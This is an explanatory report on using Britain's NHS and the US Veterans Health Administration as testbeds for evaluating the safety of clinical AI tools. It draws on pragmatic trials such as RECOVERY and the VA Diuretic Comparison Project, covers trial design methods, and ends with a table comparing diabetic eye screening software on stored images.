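# Public Health Systems as Real-World Testbeds for AI Safety Evaluation

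## What a health-system testbed is and why one is proposed

A public health system is a publicly funded network that provides care to a large population. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) are two of the biggest. Hospitals already use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read mammograms, write up consultations and warn staff about patients who may be getting worse. Showing that these tools are safe in ordinary use is harder than showing that they pass a test. One proposal is to use a public health system as a testbed, where independent evaluators could follow many AI systems used in the care of real patients and measure what happens.

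England has by far the largest of the four national services that make up the NHS, covering about 57 million people. The Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* (2026) points out that most systems of this type run at a provincial or local level. Family doctors in England had 63.4 million patients on their lists in July 2026, according to Wessex LMCs' *NHSE Appointment Data June 2026* (2026). This exceeds the population partly because lists keep people who have moved away or died. Taxes pay for nearly all of the service, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 to 2027 financial directions to NHS England* (2026) cap day-to-day spending at £215.4 billion for the year.

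In England, a national body called NHS England allocates the money and writes most of the guidance, regional boards buy care, and trusts run the hospitals. The government plans to merge NHS England into the health department by March 2027, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) impact summary. The bill would let the health secretary direct the regional boards and cap what any trust spends. It was at committee stage in the House of Lords when the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) appeared in late October. Anyone who negotiates a testbed with the English NHS now may have a different counterpart by spring 2027.

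The VHA is smaller, and its owner, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), runs it more directly. The VA's *Veterans Health Administration* page lists 9.1 million enrolled veterans and 1,380 facilities, including 170 medical centres. Congress sets its budget, which for fiscal year 2026 was $116 billion plus a large share of a separate $52.7 billion fund related to toxic exposures during service, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Veterans Affairs FY2026 Appropriations* (2026).

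### Testbeds, pilots, sandboxes and trials

A testbed is a standing arrangement of sites, data links and rules that lets evaluators study many AI systems in real care. The host institution is the health system that supplies the patients, staff and data.

People use "testbed" loosely, but a testbed differs from a pilot, a single trial and a regulatory sandbox. A pilot tries one product at a few sites, usually to learn whether staff can work with it and whether to buy more, and often has no comparison group. A single trial has a comparison group and may be excellent, but its team negotiates site agreements, data extraction and ethics approval for one question and then lets them lapse. A regulatory sandbox is a legal device. In *Could the VA Be the Key to Lowering the Cost*, the health policy researcher Kev Coleman (2025) describes it as a temporary waiver of specific obligations for a promising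 class of products, so that regulators can use the results when they write later rules. A testbed doesn't need such a waiver, and a sandbox may not produce any useful measurements.

In AI laboratories, "AI safety evaluation" often covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with building weapons. In a hospital, it means finding out whether a system causes harm, how, how often and to whom, much as in drug safety. The remedy depends on how the harm occurs. If a model misreads scans, its developer has to fix it, but a better model will not help if the scans are read correctly and the warning goes to an inbox that nobody opens at night.

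### Why benchmarks leave the question open

Most published tests of medical language models have been exams. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, objects that such tests measure little of the work hospitals want done. A review cited in the article found that only 5 per cent of studies of these models used real patient data, and very few looked at writing prescriptions, summarising conversations or talking to patients.

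Better benchmarks would solve part of this problem. Raji wants tests built from records of how clinicians actually use the tools, and those would be an improvement. But some of the harm arises outside the model, so these tests would miss it even if the model scored perfectly.

For example, a warning tool might catch 90 per cent of patients with a condition and correctly give no warning for 90 per cent of those without it. In a hospital ward where 20 per cent of patients have the condition, about seven in ten of its warnings are right. In a clinic where 2 per cent have it, fewer than one in six are. The tool is equally accurate in both places by the usual measures, but clinic staff will see so many false alarms that some will stop checking the warnings. If the clinic has also dropped the manual check that the tool replaced, patients with the condition may then be worse off than before.

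A model's accuracy also often drops when it is used in a new setting. Coleman quotes a review describing a model that was trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from one health system and performed significantly worse on X-rays from another. Possible causes include differences in equipment, patients and the timing of measurements. Developers can test for these shifts on stored data from other hospitals, but they can only find out what staff will do with the output by observing the model in use.

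### What a fair comparison requires

Evaluating AI in real use is also difficult because hospitals are dangerous with or without it. *The Risk of Standing Still* (Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that governments should judge a tool against the care patients get now, with its delays and missed diagnoses, and should stop treating inaction as the safe choice. The paper cites an algorithm in San Diego that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and credits it with cutting deaths in hospital by 17 per cent.

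Present care does seem the right standard, but a percentage like that one is reliable only if the comparison behind it is fair. Suppose a hospital switches on a sepsis alert in March and finds fewer deaths by July. Deaths might have fallen anyway, because winter brings sicker patients. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when something other than the tool differs between the two sets of patients and also affects the outcome. It can just as easily hide harm, since deaths may still fall when a hospital introduces a harmful tool as winter ends.

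The usual defence is to include a control group of patients who get existing care over the same period, and to assign patients to the two groups at random. If a computer in effect flips a coin to decide who gets the tool, the groups will differ only by chance in age, illness, season and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. These chance differences shrink as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference in results chance might plausibly produce.

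Randomising individual patients often makes little sense when testing AI tools. A doctor who sees an AI tool's alerts for half of her patients may start looking for the same signs in the other half, which reduces the difference between the two groups. Evaluators therefore assign whole clusters, such as clinics or wards. This yields less information per patient, because patients in one clinic share staff and habits and so tend to have similar outcomes. If each clinic has *m* patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then *N* patients provide only about as much information as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.02, ten thousand patients in 20 clinics of 500 are equivalent to about 910 independent patients, while the same ten thousand in 200 clinics of 50 are equivalent to about 5,050. A network's number of sites can therefore matter more than its number of patients,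 and the number of sites is a better reason to use the NHS or the VHA than the number of patients.

Under intention-to-treat analysis, evaluators compare the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not staff used the tool. Counting only the patients for whom staff used it can make a useless tool look effective. Suppose the sepsis alert has no effect. In each group of 1,000 patients, 600 arrive on quiet shifts, when 4 per cent die, and 400 arrive on busy shifts, when 9 per cent die, so each group has 60 deaths. If staff in the alert group use the alert only on quiet shifts, an analyst who counts only the patients for whom they used it will find 4 per cent mortality, against 6 per cent in the control group, and wrongly conclude that the alert prevented a third of deaths. Intention-to-treat analysis includes all the patients in each group and finds 6 per cent mortality in both.

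The rule can understate danger in safety work. If staff ignore a dangerous tool half the time, the comparison will show roughly half the danger that a hospital would face if its staff always followed the tool. Evaluators therefore need a log of actual use alongside the main result.

### The argument for the VHA

In a paper published in July 2025 by the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, Coleman proposes a demonstration project that would cut a health system's spending by a set amount, such as 15 per cent, "without a material decrease in existing quality metrics". He lists seven criteria for the host and concludes that the VHA may be the most promising candidate in the country. Most of his premises would also apply to a safety evaluation, though some are stronger than others.

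He first argues that the host should treat at least 1 per cent of the US population, with patients in every state, because an AI system that works on one population may fail on another. The VHA easily meets this requirement, and its many sites also help with the cluster problem. But its patients are unrepresentative, because they are older than the general public, mostly men, and include almost no children. Tools for maternity or paediatric care would need a different host. The NHS provides both kinds of care.

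The next premise is that the VHA controls its protocols, the written rules for how staff deliver a piece of care. If a tool performs poorly, the VHA can change who responds to its output, or how, and try again across its facilities. But this control is limited, because veterans can often choose outside doctors at the VA's expense. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA Community Care contributed more than $36B to local economies* (2026) puts that spending at over $36 billion in fiscal year 2025, compared with $101 billion on the department's own care. Roughly a quarter of the combined sum therefore goes to clinicians whose protocols the VHA does not write. A VA clinic could use an AI tool in a patient's care, and the patient could suffer the consequences in a private hospital.

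The third premise is data. The VHA is both insurer and provider, so it holds bills as well as clinical records, and an evaluator could trace a patient from the tool's output to later treatment and its cost. The claims should also show at least some of the care patients receive in outside hospitals. But the VHA is partway through replacing its record system. Veterans Affairs Secretary Doug Collins told senators in *Statement of the Honorable Douglas A. Collins* (2026) that 13 more sites would switch in 2026 and that the department was ready to switch another 26 in 2027. Evaluators will therefore have to draw outcomes from two systems for years, and any study that spans a site's changeover risks mistaking the effect of the new record system for the effect of AI. England is further behind on linking records. The Health Bill would let ministers compel family doctors, hospitals and care homes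 to supply data for a single patient record. The Nuffield Trust thinks this record could transform care, but notes that past national NHS computing projects have often failed through poor execution.

Coleman also sees an advantage in the VHA being a federal agency, because it operates outside state AI laws that could hinder experiments. That is convenient for a cost project, but whether it benefits a safety project depends on what the state laws were protecting and whether the testbed's own rules replace those protections.

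Coleman's last premise is that the VHA gains when care gets cheaper, because it pays for the care it delivers and keeps any savings. Hospitals that charge for each service lose income when care gets cheaper, so they have little reason to look hard for savings. Coleman concludes that the VHA has no conflict of interest in reducing spending.

That is true of expenditure but not of safety. A payer that wants savings has good reason to reject a tool that is expensive and useless, but much less reason to look for harm from one that is cheap and slightly worse than a clinician. Coleman writes that fully autonomous services have the greatest potential to lower costs. These services also have no clinician to catch errors. He would require them to be at least as accurate as the average clinician, add no health risk, and produce output a patient can understand unaided. If the VHA judges whether a tool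 meets these conditions, it has a financial interest in the answer.

In July 2024 the VHA told Congress that it needed nearly $12 billion more than planned for the following fiscal year. *Improved Oversight Could Strengthen Processes for Estimating Health Care Funding* (GAO, 2026) reports that the estimate later fell to about $6.6 billion, in part because the VHA delayed hiring and limited purchases of new medical equipment. An institution under that kind of budget pressure will find it hard to switch off a tool that stands in for staff it has not hired. The NHS has a fixed spending limit and about 6 million people waiting for treatment, so it is no more neutral than the VHA.

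A payer with lifelong patients, such as the VHA, also pays for its mistakes, because a cancer it misses costs more to treat later. This gives the VHA a stake in safety that a software vendor lacks. That stake is incomplete, though, because the later bill falls on a later budget, and a patient who dies early may cost less than one who lives.

Coleman's design would make the problem worse in one respect. He wants the savings target to stand alone, because a project with secondary goals could miss its main one and use the others to justify continuing. This is shrewd project management, but it leaves safety to existing quality metrics, which hospitals built to catch failures they already knew about. A new kind of error could occur without changing any of those metrics. A safety testbed would have to make harm a main outcome and have someone other than the payer measure it.

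### Four conditions

The VHA's suitability for saving money therefore does not show whether it or the NHS could host a trustworthy safety evaluation. The evidence on that question can be judged against four conditions.

1. Access to real care. Evaluators can study the tool as ordinary staff use it on ordinary patients, and can follow those patients for long enough to see harm, including harm that surfaces at another provider.
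2. A fair comparison. Similar patients receive present care over the same period, preferably by random assignment, and the evaluators choose their outcomes before they see any results.
3. Protection of patients. Somebody watches for harm while the study runs and has the power to stop it, and an ethics body has decided what patients must know and agree to.
4. Freedom to report bad results. Evaluators can publish what they find without permission from the host or the vendor, and keep their funding and data access afterwards.

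A wealthy and well-organised health system could arrange most of this by spending money and hiring good statisticians. Freedom to report is harder to secure, because the institution that grants access to patients and records is often the one that a bad result would embarrass. The Health Bill would change England's arrangements for this by moving the NHS's currently separate safety investigator into the care regulator, behind an "internal wall". The Nuffield Trust sees no clear case for the move.

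## How pragmatic trial networks work and what they have achieved

Researchers have run randomised trials inside working health systems for decades, mostly to compare drugs. The record of these trials is the best guide to whether evaluators could test AI tools in real care in the NHS or the VHA and get a fair comparison.

Most of these are pragmatic trials, which run under ordinary care conditions, with few exclusions, to learn whether something works in practice. The older model, the explanatory trial, tests whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, usually with its own nurses, visits and forms. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence Solution Effectiveness* (Jin, Noseworthy and Yao, 2024) describes nine features that make a trial more or less pragmatic, such as who can join, how much freedom clinicians have, and whether patients get follow-up beyond normal care. A trial can be more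 pragmatic on some of these features than on others.

### An embedded trial, step by step

The VA's Diuretic Comparison Project is a good example of how pragmatic trials work, partly because its leaders have been open about what failed. It compared two pills for high blood pressure, hydrochlorothiazide and chlorthalidone, in 13,523 older veterans. VA doctors treated the two as interchangeable and nearly always prescribed hydrochlorothiazide, although indirect evidence suggested that chlorthalidone might cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth.

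Earlier VA trials of this sort stayed small because doctors had to describe the study during appointments and recruited very few patients, according to a presentation by the VA medical centre that led the project (Minneapolis VAMC, 2016). Hiring a research nurse at each site would have solved that but removed the savings. The new trial instead used central teams in Boston and Minneapolis for as much of the work as possible.

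The VA trial began with a search of the electronic record for patients over 65 who took hydrochlorothiazide and whose latest systolic blood pressure was at least 120. Researchers call a search rule like this a computable phenotype, and it finds the right patients only if the record is accurate. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory, a US government programme, has supported 32 large embedded trials since 2012, according to *Collection of implementation-related data in pragmatic clinical trials*. One of them tests treatments for chronic back pain in Utah. *Computable phenotypes for research using real-world data* reports that diagnoses in the trial's clinic records contained enough errors that physical therapists had to confirm by phone that each patient qualified. In the VA trial, nurses checked each patient's record before randomisation.

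Next, each family doctor received one alert in the record system, with an order to sign or discard. Signing it allowed the team to contact all of that doctor's eligible patients. About 69 per cent of the doctors agreed. The team then posted information to the patients and phoned them to ask for consent. When a patient consented, the doctor received another order to approve and could still keep the patient out. Doctors kept out 7 per cent of consenting patients. *Pragmatic Clinical Trials at the VA* (Ishani, 2022) lists the requests made to doctors under the heading "Every click is sacred". A typical doctor had three patients in the trial and saw about six alerts in total.

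The Boston centre then assigned the patient at random, and the assignment appeared as a note in the record. The doctor also received a prescription to sign if the patient was to switch to chlorthalidone, while staying on hydrochlorothiazide required no action. This is embedded randomisation, in which random assignment is part of routine care and the outcomes come from existing data.

After that, care went on as usual. The local pharmacy supplied the pills without a research label, and the doctor could change the dose or stop the drug at any time. The trial required no extra visits or tests.

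Collecting outcomes automatically still took careful preparation. The planners expected half of all strokes, heart attacks and deaths to occur outside the VA, so they added data from the national death index and claims from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans. They excluded patients known to be in Medicare's private plans, whose outcomes they could not have tracked. They also had to check how reliable diagnosis codes were, since hospitals write them largely for billing. Reviewers read 450 VA charts to find which combinations of codes correctly identified heart failure more than 90 per cent of the time. For strokes, the team used software to read clinical notes.

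Eighteen people ran the trial across 72 medical centres and 4,128 doctors, with no study staff at any site. Its planned cost was under $750 a patient, compared with more than $15,000 for SPRINT, a conventional blood-pressure trial.

Jin and colleagues warn that figures like these can mislead, because embedding a trial often moves costs from the research budget to clinic staff. The burden in this trial seems to have been light. *Provider experiences with and attitudes about an embedded pragmatic clinical trial* (Leatherman, Beaudette-Zlatanova and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 84 per cent of the doctors who responded said the trial took them 15 minutes a month or less. But only 4 per cent of the trial's doctors completed the survey, and the most overworked were probably the least likely to respond.

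The trial was cheap but slow. The planners allowed three years for recruitment, but it took more than five. Within months of enrolling the first patient, they paused recruitment to rewrite the invitations because too few people were accepting. Hospitals hesitated to join because they had no local investigator to argue for the trial, and their chiefs of staff, research and pharmacy all had to sign a memorandum. The VA call centre that the team hired had other priorities and no research experience, so the team eventually built its own.

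In *Practical issues in pragmatic trials*, Ferguson, Leatherman and colleagues say that customising the VA's electronic record was the biggest problem. They credit the trial's success mainly to collaboration between researchers, regulators, clinicians and administrative staff at the sites. The VA's uniform record also played a major part, and they expect such trials to be harder in health systems without one. The VA is still replacing that record, so for some years a new trial there would have to customise both the old and new systems.

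### Assigning patients, clinics or start dates

The diuretic trial assigned each patient to a treatment individually. Individual assignment yields the most information from a given number of people, and it works for pills because one patient's pill does not affect anyone else's blood pressure.

When an intervention changes how staff work, evaluators usually have to randomise by clinician, ward or clinic rather than by patient, so they need more patients to get equally precise results. Staff also know which group their clinic is in before patients arrive, so if they choose whom to enrol, they may enrol different kinds of patients in the two groups. Evaluators can avoid this by including every patient whose record meets the trial's criteria.

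Health systems often want a new tool at all their sites but cannot install it everywhere at once. A stepped-wedge trial uses this delay. All sites start without the tool, and batches of them begin using it on set dates until every site has it. In some versions, managers choose the order, as *Learning health systems* notes, but the comparison is much more trustworthy if evaluators randomize the order.

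The analysis has to account for changes over time that are unrelated to the tool. Suppose thirty hospitals adopt a useless tool, ten at a time, in April, July and October. Meanwhile, mortality is falling at all of them for some other reason, from 10 per cent of patients in the first quarter to 9, 8 and then 7 per cent. Mortality averages 9.3 per cent across all the hospital-quarters without the tool and 7.7 per cent across those with it, so the tool seems to have prevented almost a fifth of deaths. But comparing hospitals within the same quarter shows no difference. From July to September, for instance, mortality is 8 per cent both at the 20 hospitals with the tool and at the 10 without it.

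Statisticians usually handle this with a model such as

*Y*ₛₜ = αₛ + βₜ + θ*X*ₛₜ + error,

where *Y*ₛₜ is the outcome at site *s* in period *t*, αₛ is the site's usual level, βₜ is whatever was happening everywhere in that period, and *X*ₛₜ is 0 before the site gets the tool and 1 afterwards. The tool's effect is θ. If the analyst leaves out βₜ, the false benefit returns.

The VA has used this design on its own policies. *Overcoming Challenges to Evidence-Based Policy Development in a Large, Integrated Delivery System* (2018) describes a programme of large randomised evaluations of VHA initiatives, which researchers design with the officials in charge. One evaluation concerned STORM, software that sorts patients by their risk of harm from opioids. In March 2018 the VA issued a policy notice on reviewing at-risk patients' cases and randomly assigned 141 medical centres to four versions of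 the rollout. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, the evaluators had met every two weeks with the officials responsible for the policy and advised on the wording of the notice. Almost two years passed between funding and randomisation.

STORM is an important precedent because a public health system randomised nearly all of its hospitals to learn how best to use a piece of software. But the VA decides case by case whether to allow such randomisation. *Learning health systems* describes another programme that VA leaders rolled out nationally without taking the opportunity to embed research in it, and observes that health systems in a crisis may not feel able to wait for results.

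The stepped-wedge design is awkward for safety work because every site is due to get the tool before anyone knows whether it is harmful, and the number of sites without it shrinks as the evidence comes in. A drug trial that finds harm halfway through has exposed about half its patients. A stepped-wedge trial of a dangerous tool could have it running in most of the network by the time the harm is clear, unless the evaluators have agreed beforehand when to look at the data and who can halt the rollout to the next batch of sites.

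### Speed: RECOVERY

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, is the strongest evidence that a public health system can run pragmatic trials quickly. It started recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. The first patients joined on 19 March 2020. By 8 June, 176 NHS hospitals had randomised 11,303 people. On 5 June, the trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors in many countries were already giving to COVID-19 patients, did not work. On 16 June, the investigators announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved lives. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives a rate ratio of 0.64 for patients on ventilators, or about a third fewer deaths.

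RECOVERY's organisers took their method from ISIS-2, a heart attack trial of the 1980s. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* attributes the success of ISIS-2 to one idea, that busy hospitals will take part if enrolling a patient takes almost no work. RECOVERY therefore had simple entry criteria and left judgements about individual patients to local doctors. If a doctor thought dexamethasone was wrong for a patient, or the hospital had none, the patient could still enter the trial and be eligible for the other drugs. The dexamethasone analysis left out these patients, about 17 per cent of the total, so it compared only people who could have received either the drug or usual care.

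Of the trials here, RECOVERY comes closest to being a testbed. It is a platform trial, so treatments can enter and leave while the sites, approvals and data links stay in place. By the time *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* appeared, the organisers had closed three groups and were testing four other treatments. *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* lists results for 14 treatments. The drugs also shared a control group, whereas separate trials would each have needed their own. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* compares 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care, who could also serve as the comparison for other drugs.

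However, a network cannot always use all its hospitals to test a product. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that only 27 British hospitals, out of the 177 in the trial, took part in RECOVERY's test of dimethyl fumarate, a drug for multiple sclerosis and psoriasis.

The trial was fast for several reasons, not all of which would apply to a testbed. The emergency gave hospitals and regulators a reason to put the trial first. The main outcome was death within 28 days, so results came quickly. Dexamethasone was an old, cheap drug, and 95 per cent of the patients assigned to it received at least one dose. The NHS already had a national clinical research network to support the hospitals, which a government can keep funding between emergencies.

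### Registries and unlicensed products

A few years earlier, the Swedish trial TASTE showed how little a trial can cost when the data system already exists. Doctors treating a heart attack entered the patient in a national registry, as they would have done anyway, and the registry assigned the patient at random to one of two groups. In one group, doctors sucked the clot out of the blocked artery before widening it, and in the other they only widened it. Ole Fröbert and colleagues reported in 2013 that, among 7,244 patients, 2.8 per cent died within 30 days with clot removal and 3.0 per cent without, a difference well within chance. In a commentary on the trial, Michael Lauer and Ralph D'Agostino put its extra cost at about $50 a patient.

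TASTE was cheap because it compared two things that Swedish cardiologists already did, on an outcome that the state already recorded for everybody. The Salford Lung Study was harder to run because it tested a new once-daily inhaler that did not yet have a licence. It took place in and around Salford, in north-west England, with separate trials for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a progressive lung disease. The asthma trial enrolled 4,233 people at 74 general practices, according to *Linkage of primary care prescribing records and pharmacy dispensing Records*. For a year, patients either used the new inhaler or continued their existing treatment.

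Because the Salford Lung Study gave an unlicensed drug to people in ordinary care, someone had to watch for harm continuously. *The Salford Lung Study protocol* (Bakerly, Woodcock and colleagues, 2015) describes an electronic record that let the researchers see safety data in real time. In the COPD trial, study staff still had to read through a patient's record by hand and enter what they found when an automated alert prompted them, according to *Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease exacerbation episodes derived from electronic health record data*. This kind of monitoring costs far more than TASTE's, and a new AI tool would probably need something like it.

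*Can medicines development improve outcomes in asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* reports that patients who started the new inhaler did better than those who continued with usual care. One reason for caution is that everybody knew who had the new inhaler. People may report feeling better because they have been given something new, or use it more carefully than an inhaler they have had for years. The same could happen when half the clinics in a trial get a new AI tool and the other half carry on as before. Another reason for caution is that GlaxoSmithKline, which made the inhaler, employed several of the people who wrote the protocol.

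### Null results that are hard to read

Two large American trials, the VA's diuretic trial and ADAPTABLE, found no difference between the treatments they compared. One result is fairly informative and the other much less so, mainly because of what patients did after randomisation.

ADAPTABLE compared two daily doses of aspirin, 81 mg and 325 mg, in people with heart disease. It was the first trial to use PCORnet, which links the records of many independent US health systems. Jones, Mulder and colleagues (2021) report in *Comparative Effectiveness of Aspirin Dosing in Cardiovascular Disease* that the team approached about 450,000 eligible patients. About 50,000 visited the trial's website and 15,076 enrolled, roughly one in thirty of those approached. The team had planned for 20,000 and cut the target midway. After a median of 26 months, 7.28 per cent of the low-dose group and 7.51 per cent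 of the high-dose group had died or gone to hospital with a heart attack or stroke. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events in the two groups, was 1.02 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 1.14).

But 41.6 per cent of the patients assigned to the high dose switched to a different dose, against 7.1 per cent of the low-dose group. This is not very surprising, because most patients were already taking the low dose when they joined and bought their own aspirin at the pharmacy. Half of them therefore had to change a habit, with little help from the trial. If all the switchers had switched on the first day, the trial would have shown only about half of any real difference between the doses. On that rough assumption, a result that allows for up to 14 per cent more events on the low dose would allow for nearly 30 per cent more among people who kept to their assigned doses.

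Comparing patients by the dose they actually took does not reliably fix this. When Jones and colleagues did so, the low dose looked 25 per cent worse, a statistically significant difference. They rightly distrust that result, because people who bruise, bleed or fall ill tend to come off the high dose, so those who stay on it are healthier to begin with.

ADAPTABLE showed that if doctors recommend the high dose to patients like these, many will not take it and the group as a whole will do no better. That is useful to someone writing a guideline, but much less so to someone who wants to know whether the high dose is dangerous. Only 97 patients in the whole trial had a major bleed, and the confidence interval ran from 21 per cent fewer major bleeds on the low dose to 77 per cent more, so wide that a serious harm could easily have gone undetected.

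Adherence was better in the diuretic trial. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports that 15.4 per cent of the chlorthalidone group switched back to hydrochlorothiazide at some point, while 3.8 per cent of the hydrochlorothiazide group switched the opposite way. *Developing and evaluating per-protocol adherence definitions in a large pragmatic clinical trial* (Anand, Hau and colleagues, 2026) found that about 60 per cent of patients stayed on their assigned drug without switching, stopping treatment or leaving a gap of more than 90 days between refills. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Diuretic Comparison Project* (2022) summary, 10.4 per cent of patients on chlorthalidone and 10.0 per cent on hydrochlorothiazide had a major event (hazard ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.16).

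Even so, the planners had designed the trial to detect a 17.5 per cent reduction, and the result is consistent with a reduction of at most 6 per cent. If the measured difference were only 60 per cent of the real one, that limit would rise to about 10 per cent. A benefit of the size the planners hoped for is therefore unlikely, at least at these fairly low doses and in a group that was 97 per cent male. The subgroup who had already had a heart attack or stroke did seem to benefit, but the American College of Cardiology, in its summary, treats this as an idea for another trial, which seems right given the overall result.

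The trial did find a harm. Low potassium was more common on chlorthalidone, at 6.0 per cent against 4.4 per cent. Most of that gap is probably real, since doctors have long worried about this side effect. Some of it may come from closer attention, because the doctors knew which patients had switched. Of the doctors who answered the survey, 13 per cent had booked extra visits, for blood tests among other reasons. Similarly, a hospital that has just installed an AI tool may find more errors because it is looking harder for them.

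Records also have gaps unrelated to patients' choices. *Chlorthalidone vs Hydrochlorothiazide and Kidney Outcomes in Patients With Hypertension* (Ishani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) had to exclude from its analysis of kidney damage the 9 per cent of the trial's patients who lacked the necessary blood tests. An embedded trial that adds no tests of its own can measure only what doctors happened to order. Anand and colleagues could see when patients stopped collecting a drug but usually not why, because any recorded reasons were in free-text notes that would have taken too long to read. This is a serious loss for a safety evaluation, since a patient who stops a drug because it made her faint looks the same in the pharmacy data as one who moved house.

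### What carries over to AI

The same basic methods need little change to evaluate AI tools. Evaluators can find patients by searching patient records, assign them or their clinics centrally, and follow them through hospital data, insurance claims and death registers. Assignment may even be easier than in the diuretic trial, which needed a doctor's signature for each patient, because software can show or withhold its output according to a random list. A shared control group like RECOVERY's would suit a health system that wants to compare several products for the same job.

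The pace is a bigger problem. Chlorthalidone was the same drug when the VA trial ended in 2022 as when it began in 2016. Jin and colleagues point out that AI products, unlike drugs, may change while a health system is using them. Over six years a developer would probably replace its model many times, and the trial's result would describe a product no longer on sale. AI trials therefore need to be closer in length to RECOVERY, which favours tools whose effects show up within weeks, such as those for emergency care. A tool that helps doctors decide whom to screen for cancer might need years of follow-up, however well the evaluators organise the trial.

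Use is also harder to interpret. Pharmacy records show which drugs were dispensed, not whether patients took them. In Salford, researchers had to match prescriptions to dispensing records by comparing free text, because the two had no common identifier. Software can keep a much better log, with the time each warning appeared and whether anyone opened it, but the log cannot show whether the warning changed the doctor's mind. This matters because most AI tools work only through what staff do next, whereas a pill works even if the doctor has no faith in it. Jin and colleagues think researchers often rush past checking that clinicians find a tool usable, and they note that even a well-designed trial cannot detect the effect of something that few people use. ADAPTABLE's patients went back to the aspirin dose they were used to, and staff who have worked without a tool for years may likewise go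 back to working without it.

Jin and colleagues also argue that many AI tools can skip the early phases of drug-style testing because they only support decisions and so carry little risk. This is plausible for software that sorts a waiting list, but much less so for the autonomous services that Coleman hopes will save the VHA money. The diuretic trial could run with so little supervision because both drugs had been used for decades and doctors already considered them equivalent. The Salford study, in which staff read the records as alerts came in, is the better model for a new AI system whose failures nobody has yet catalogued.

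Trials that rely on routine data are also limited in their choice of outcomes. They work best with events that every hospital records in the same way, above all death. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such outcomes respond weakly to most interventions. A tool that delays a few diagnoses by a month may do real harm without detectably changing the death rate. Data on smaller events can be hard to interpret. The BEST-ICU team, which ran a Collaboratory trial in intensive care, concluded that electronic records capture events but not necessarily their context. For example, a record might show that a nurse overrode an alarm but not whether she was right to do so.

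Generalising from one health system is risky even for drugs. *An Overview of the VA Point of Care Program*, a presentation from MAVERIC, the VA research centre in Boston that coordinated the diuretic trial, warns that findings may not apply beyond the VA and calls this "locally selfish" learning. A diuretic acts on the kidneys in much the same way in any health system, but the effect of an AI tool depends on the local record system, the staffing and who answers the alerts. A good result in the VHA would therefore be weaker evidence about the NHS for an AI tool than for a drug.

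Finally, an AI tool has to be connected to each site's record system. RECOVERY could start in days partly because hospitals already knew how to give a steroid and several of the other drugs it tested. Ferguson and colleagues, by contrast, found that adapting even a single, uniform record system was the hardest part of a trial that needed only a few new alerts and orders. If every AI product needed its own connection, a testbed would be little more than a series of single trials. The host would need to build one connection that many products could use and keep it running between evaluations, as the NHS does with its research network.

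## Testing AI on stored patient records, and who may use them

Evaluators can learn a lot about an AI system before it affects anyone's care by running it on records that a health system already holds and comparing its output with clinicians' decisions. A bad product does no harm in such a test, and evaluators can compare several products on exactly the same cases. In the most thorough example, researchers from City St George's, University of London, Moorfields Eye Hospital and their partners used a platform in London to compare commercial systems that look for diabetic eye disease.

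### Eight products on the same photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness. The NHS in England photographs the eyes of people with diabetes every year or two, and up to three trained graders look at each person's images. They review over 12 million images a year, so software that identified healthy eyes could reduce their workload. Scotland has used a rule-based program since 2011, according to Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*.

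Companies usually test such products on images they have chosen themselves. Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Evaluation of Clinical AI for Analysis of Medical Images*, describe a way to run the software where the patient images are stored instead. Staff of the screening programme in north-east London took the images from every visit in 2021 and 2022 (1.2 million images from 202,886 visits), replaced identifying details with codes, and put the images into a trusted research environment. This is a secure computing space where approved researchers can analyse patient records, which do not leave it.

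The companies handed over their software but had no access to the environment where the researchers ran it. The researchers first used 6,268 sample images to confirm that each product's output could be reproduced there, then ran it on the full set. They stored the human grades and each patient's age, sex and ethnicity separately, and matched them to the software's output only after it had processed the images. A company therefore couldn't drop difficult cases or tune its product to the answers, and none had trained on these images. Installation was complete between 96 and 460 days after the invitation, and processing took from 13.5 hours to 105 days.

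Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues name each product in the results of *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. "Referable" disease is damage serious enough for the programme to consider sending the patient to a hospital eye service.

| Product | Referable disease detected, all patients (%) | White (%) | Black (%) | South Asian (%) | Share of all visits flagged (%) |
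|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 73.5 |
| EyeArt | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 48.5 |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 64.9 |
| OphtAI | 89.8 | 92.4 | 87.4 | 89.3 | 34.1 |
| DRISTi | 87.2 | 91.0 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 49.8 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 28.3 |
| MONA | 84.2 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.6 | 22.8 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 82.8 | 32.7 |

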